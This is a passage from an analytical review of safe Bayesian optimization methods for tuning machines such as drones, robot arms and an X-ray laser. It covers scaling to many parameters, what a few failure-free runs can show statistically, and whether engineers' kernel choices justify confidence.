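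### How many parameters a safe learner can tune

The vast majority of the 110 studies tuned fewer than ten parameters. The first obstacle to tuning more with SafeOpt is that it has to check a whole grid of parameter combinations in every round. With 100 values per gain, the drone's two gains gave 10,000 combinations; three gains would give a million and six a trillion. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, describe SafeOpt as difficult to apply with more than three parameters.

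The second obstacle is that a reading gives little information about settings more than a length scale away, and more computing power would not change that. The drone's range was 14 length scales wide in each direction, so it contained 196 squares one length scale wide. Six parameters of the same kind would give 7.5 million such cells. This affects a safe learner more than an ordinary optimizer, because a safe learner has to build a continuous chain of certified settings to reach a distant one.

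Kirschner and colleagues reduce the problem to a series of one-dimensional searches. Their algorithm, LineBO, draws a line through the best setting found so far, searches along it, and repeats with a new line. SafeLineBO uses SafeOpt for each search, so the grid covers only a line. One GP still models all the parameters together, so readings from one line help with the next.

Researchers tested LineBO and SafeLineBO on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an accelerator that uses fast electrons to produce short X-ray pulses. Operators regularly retune its magnets and other components to maximize the energy of the pulses. The algorithms tuned between 5 and 40 parameters, depending on the test. In one comparison, the team detuned the machine, then ran LineBO and Nelder–Mead, a standard optimizer for accelerators, twice each from the same starting point. LineBO increased the pulse energy faster and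 reached a higher value. In a separate test, SafeLineBO stayed within its safety limit. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the algorithm had found a better setting than the one experts had previously found with another optimizer.

The safety limit in this test was a minimum pulse energy, which protects the scientists using the laser from losing their beam. The accelerator must also keep electron losses below a limit, but the loss monitors were unavailable for technical reasons, so the experiment provides no evidence about those losses. It does show that SafeLineBO can keep a machine productive while tuning it.

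The result for 40 parameters comes from a single run and depended heavily on short trials. Each step on the accelerator took about 1.5 seconds, so 600 steps were less trouble than 600 drone flights would be. Searching along lines can also fail when the safe region is U-shaped. The straight path from one arm to the other leaves the region, so SafeLineBO can get stuck where SafeOpt would follow the bend to the other arm.

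In theory, the worst-case error of the method with random lines shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/(m−1)), apart from a fixed accuracy term, where K is the number of lines and m is the number of independent directions that affect the result. Halving this error takes four times as many lines when m = 5 and about 740,000 times as many when m = 40. Kirschner and colleagues also prove a much faster rate near a good setting, where the function is shaped like a bowl. A 40-parameter search is therefore realistic mainly for improving a machine that already works reasonably well.

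### What a few clean runs can establish

Suppose each run has a probability p of containing an unsafe trial. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible at the 95 per cent level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this upper limit is close to 3/n. It is 14 per cent after 20 clean runs, 3 per cent after 100, and 1 per cent after about 300. It is 63 per cent for the robot arm's three clean runs and 95 per cent for the drone's single run with linear gains.

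The arm's 150 safe trials amount to only three tests of the failure probability δ, because δ applies to a whole run of 50 trials and the trials within a run are not independent. They share one model, and many of them repeat or closely resemble settings that have already proved safe. Even if the trials were independent, an upper limit of 2 per cent on the chance of an unsafe trial would still allow a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a run of 50.

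Three runs without a failure hardly distinguish a good procedure from a mediocre one. This result would occur 97 per cent of the time if the failure rate were 1 per cent, and 88 per cent of the time if it were 4 per cent. A failure rate of 4 per cent is roughly the average for a fixed multiplier of 2 in the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues.

The GoSafeOpt paper also reports a longer test in simulation, with 20 sessions of 200 trials in which an arm had to reach a target. On average, 99.9 per cent of trials were safe, so about four of the 4,000 were not. At that rate, 150 trials on the real arm would all be safe 86 per cent of the time, so a test of that length would usually miss failures that a longer one can reveal. Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger multiplier could have prevented the failures but would have slowed learning.

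The published runs are also a favourable selection, because they came after adjustments that someone using the method on a new machine would still have to make. Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to find a range for the kernel settings and the multiplier, then adjusted the remaining settings in what they call controlled safe experiments on the arm, all before the three reported runs. The drone's safe flights with the nonlinear controller likewise came after a crash from which the team learned which limit was missing.

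Pooling results from different machines does not solve the problem. A dozen clean runs would lower the upper limit to 22 per cent, but that limit would apply to the average across the machines researchers chose to write about, not to any particular machine. Including the race car's violations would raise the limit.

More runs of the same kind could not confirm the theorem, because they do not meet its conditions. For example, the drone team's multiplier of 2 is below what Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gives at δ = 0.05 for any norm bound. The theorem is proved mathematically, so experiments are needed only to check whether its assumptions hold for a given machine. A safe run with an invalid multiplier provides little evidence about that.

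The experiments support cautious search as a practical method. On the pendulum, constrained expected improvement failed in 17 of 46 trials, or 37 per cent. If each of GoSafe's first 20 trials had carried the same independent risk, the chance of all 20 being safe would have been about 1 in 10,000. The longer length scale explains some of the difference, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to luck. Starting from a setting that works, taking small steps and stopping when the lower bound approaches the threshold avoids many failures. A few runs are enough to show this, but not whether the remaining failure rate is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

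### Do the engineers' kernel choices carry real knowledge?

An engineer might reply that this analysis ignores most of the evidence, because nobody picks a length scale at random. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the drone's length scale to 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in the gains to affect performance greatly. They knew from control theory that the performance function should be roughly quadratic, and the function the learner found looked similar. They also argue that engineers can usually choose conservative settings even when the correct ones are unknown. On this view, a clean run confirms a prediction that was already likely to be true, so an engineer should not treat it as the only evidence.

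I find much of this reply convincing as a defence of the practice.

A short length scale can make up for a multiplier that is too small, because it shrinks every step in proportion. But it does not restore the guarantee. With the drone's kernel, halving both length scales can double the norm of a broad, smooth function, so the norm bound B may have to double too. The learner becomes more cautious, but the engineer still does not know its failure probability.

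The reply is weakest for new machines. The race car's engineers presumably chose their kernel with care too, and it still led to violations. Engineers know a drone's gains from years of flying drones, and the arm's settings came partly from experiments on that arm. An engineer with an unfamiliar machine has neither source of knowledge, yet safe exploration promises to be most useful there.

Several teams could test engineers' judgement directly by writing down their kernel settings before touching a new machine, running the learner once, and reporting the result whatever happened. After 100 machines, the share of unsafe runs would show how reliable such choices are. The 16 studies in the review cannot provide this figure because they are too few and some teams adjusted their settings on the hardware before the runs they reported.
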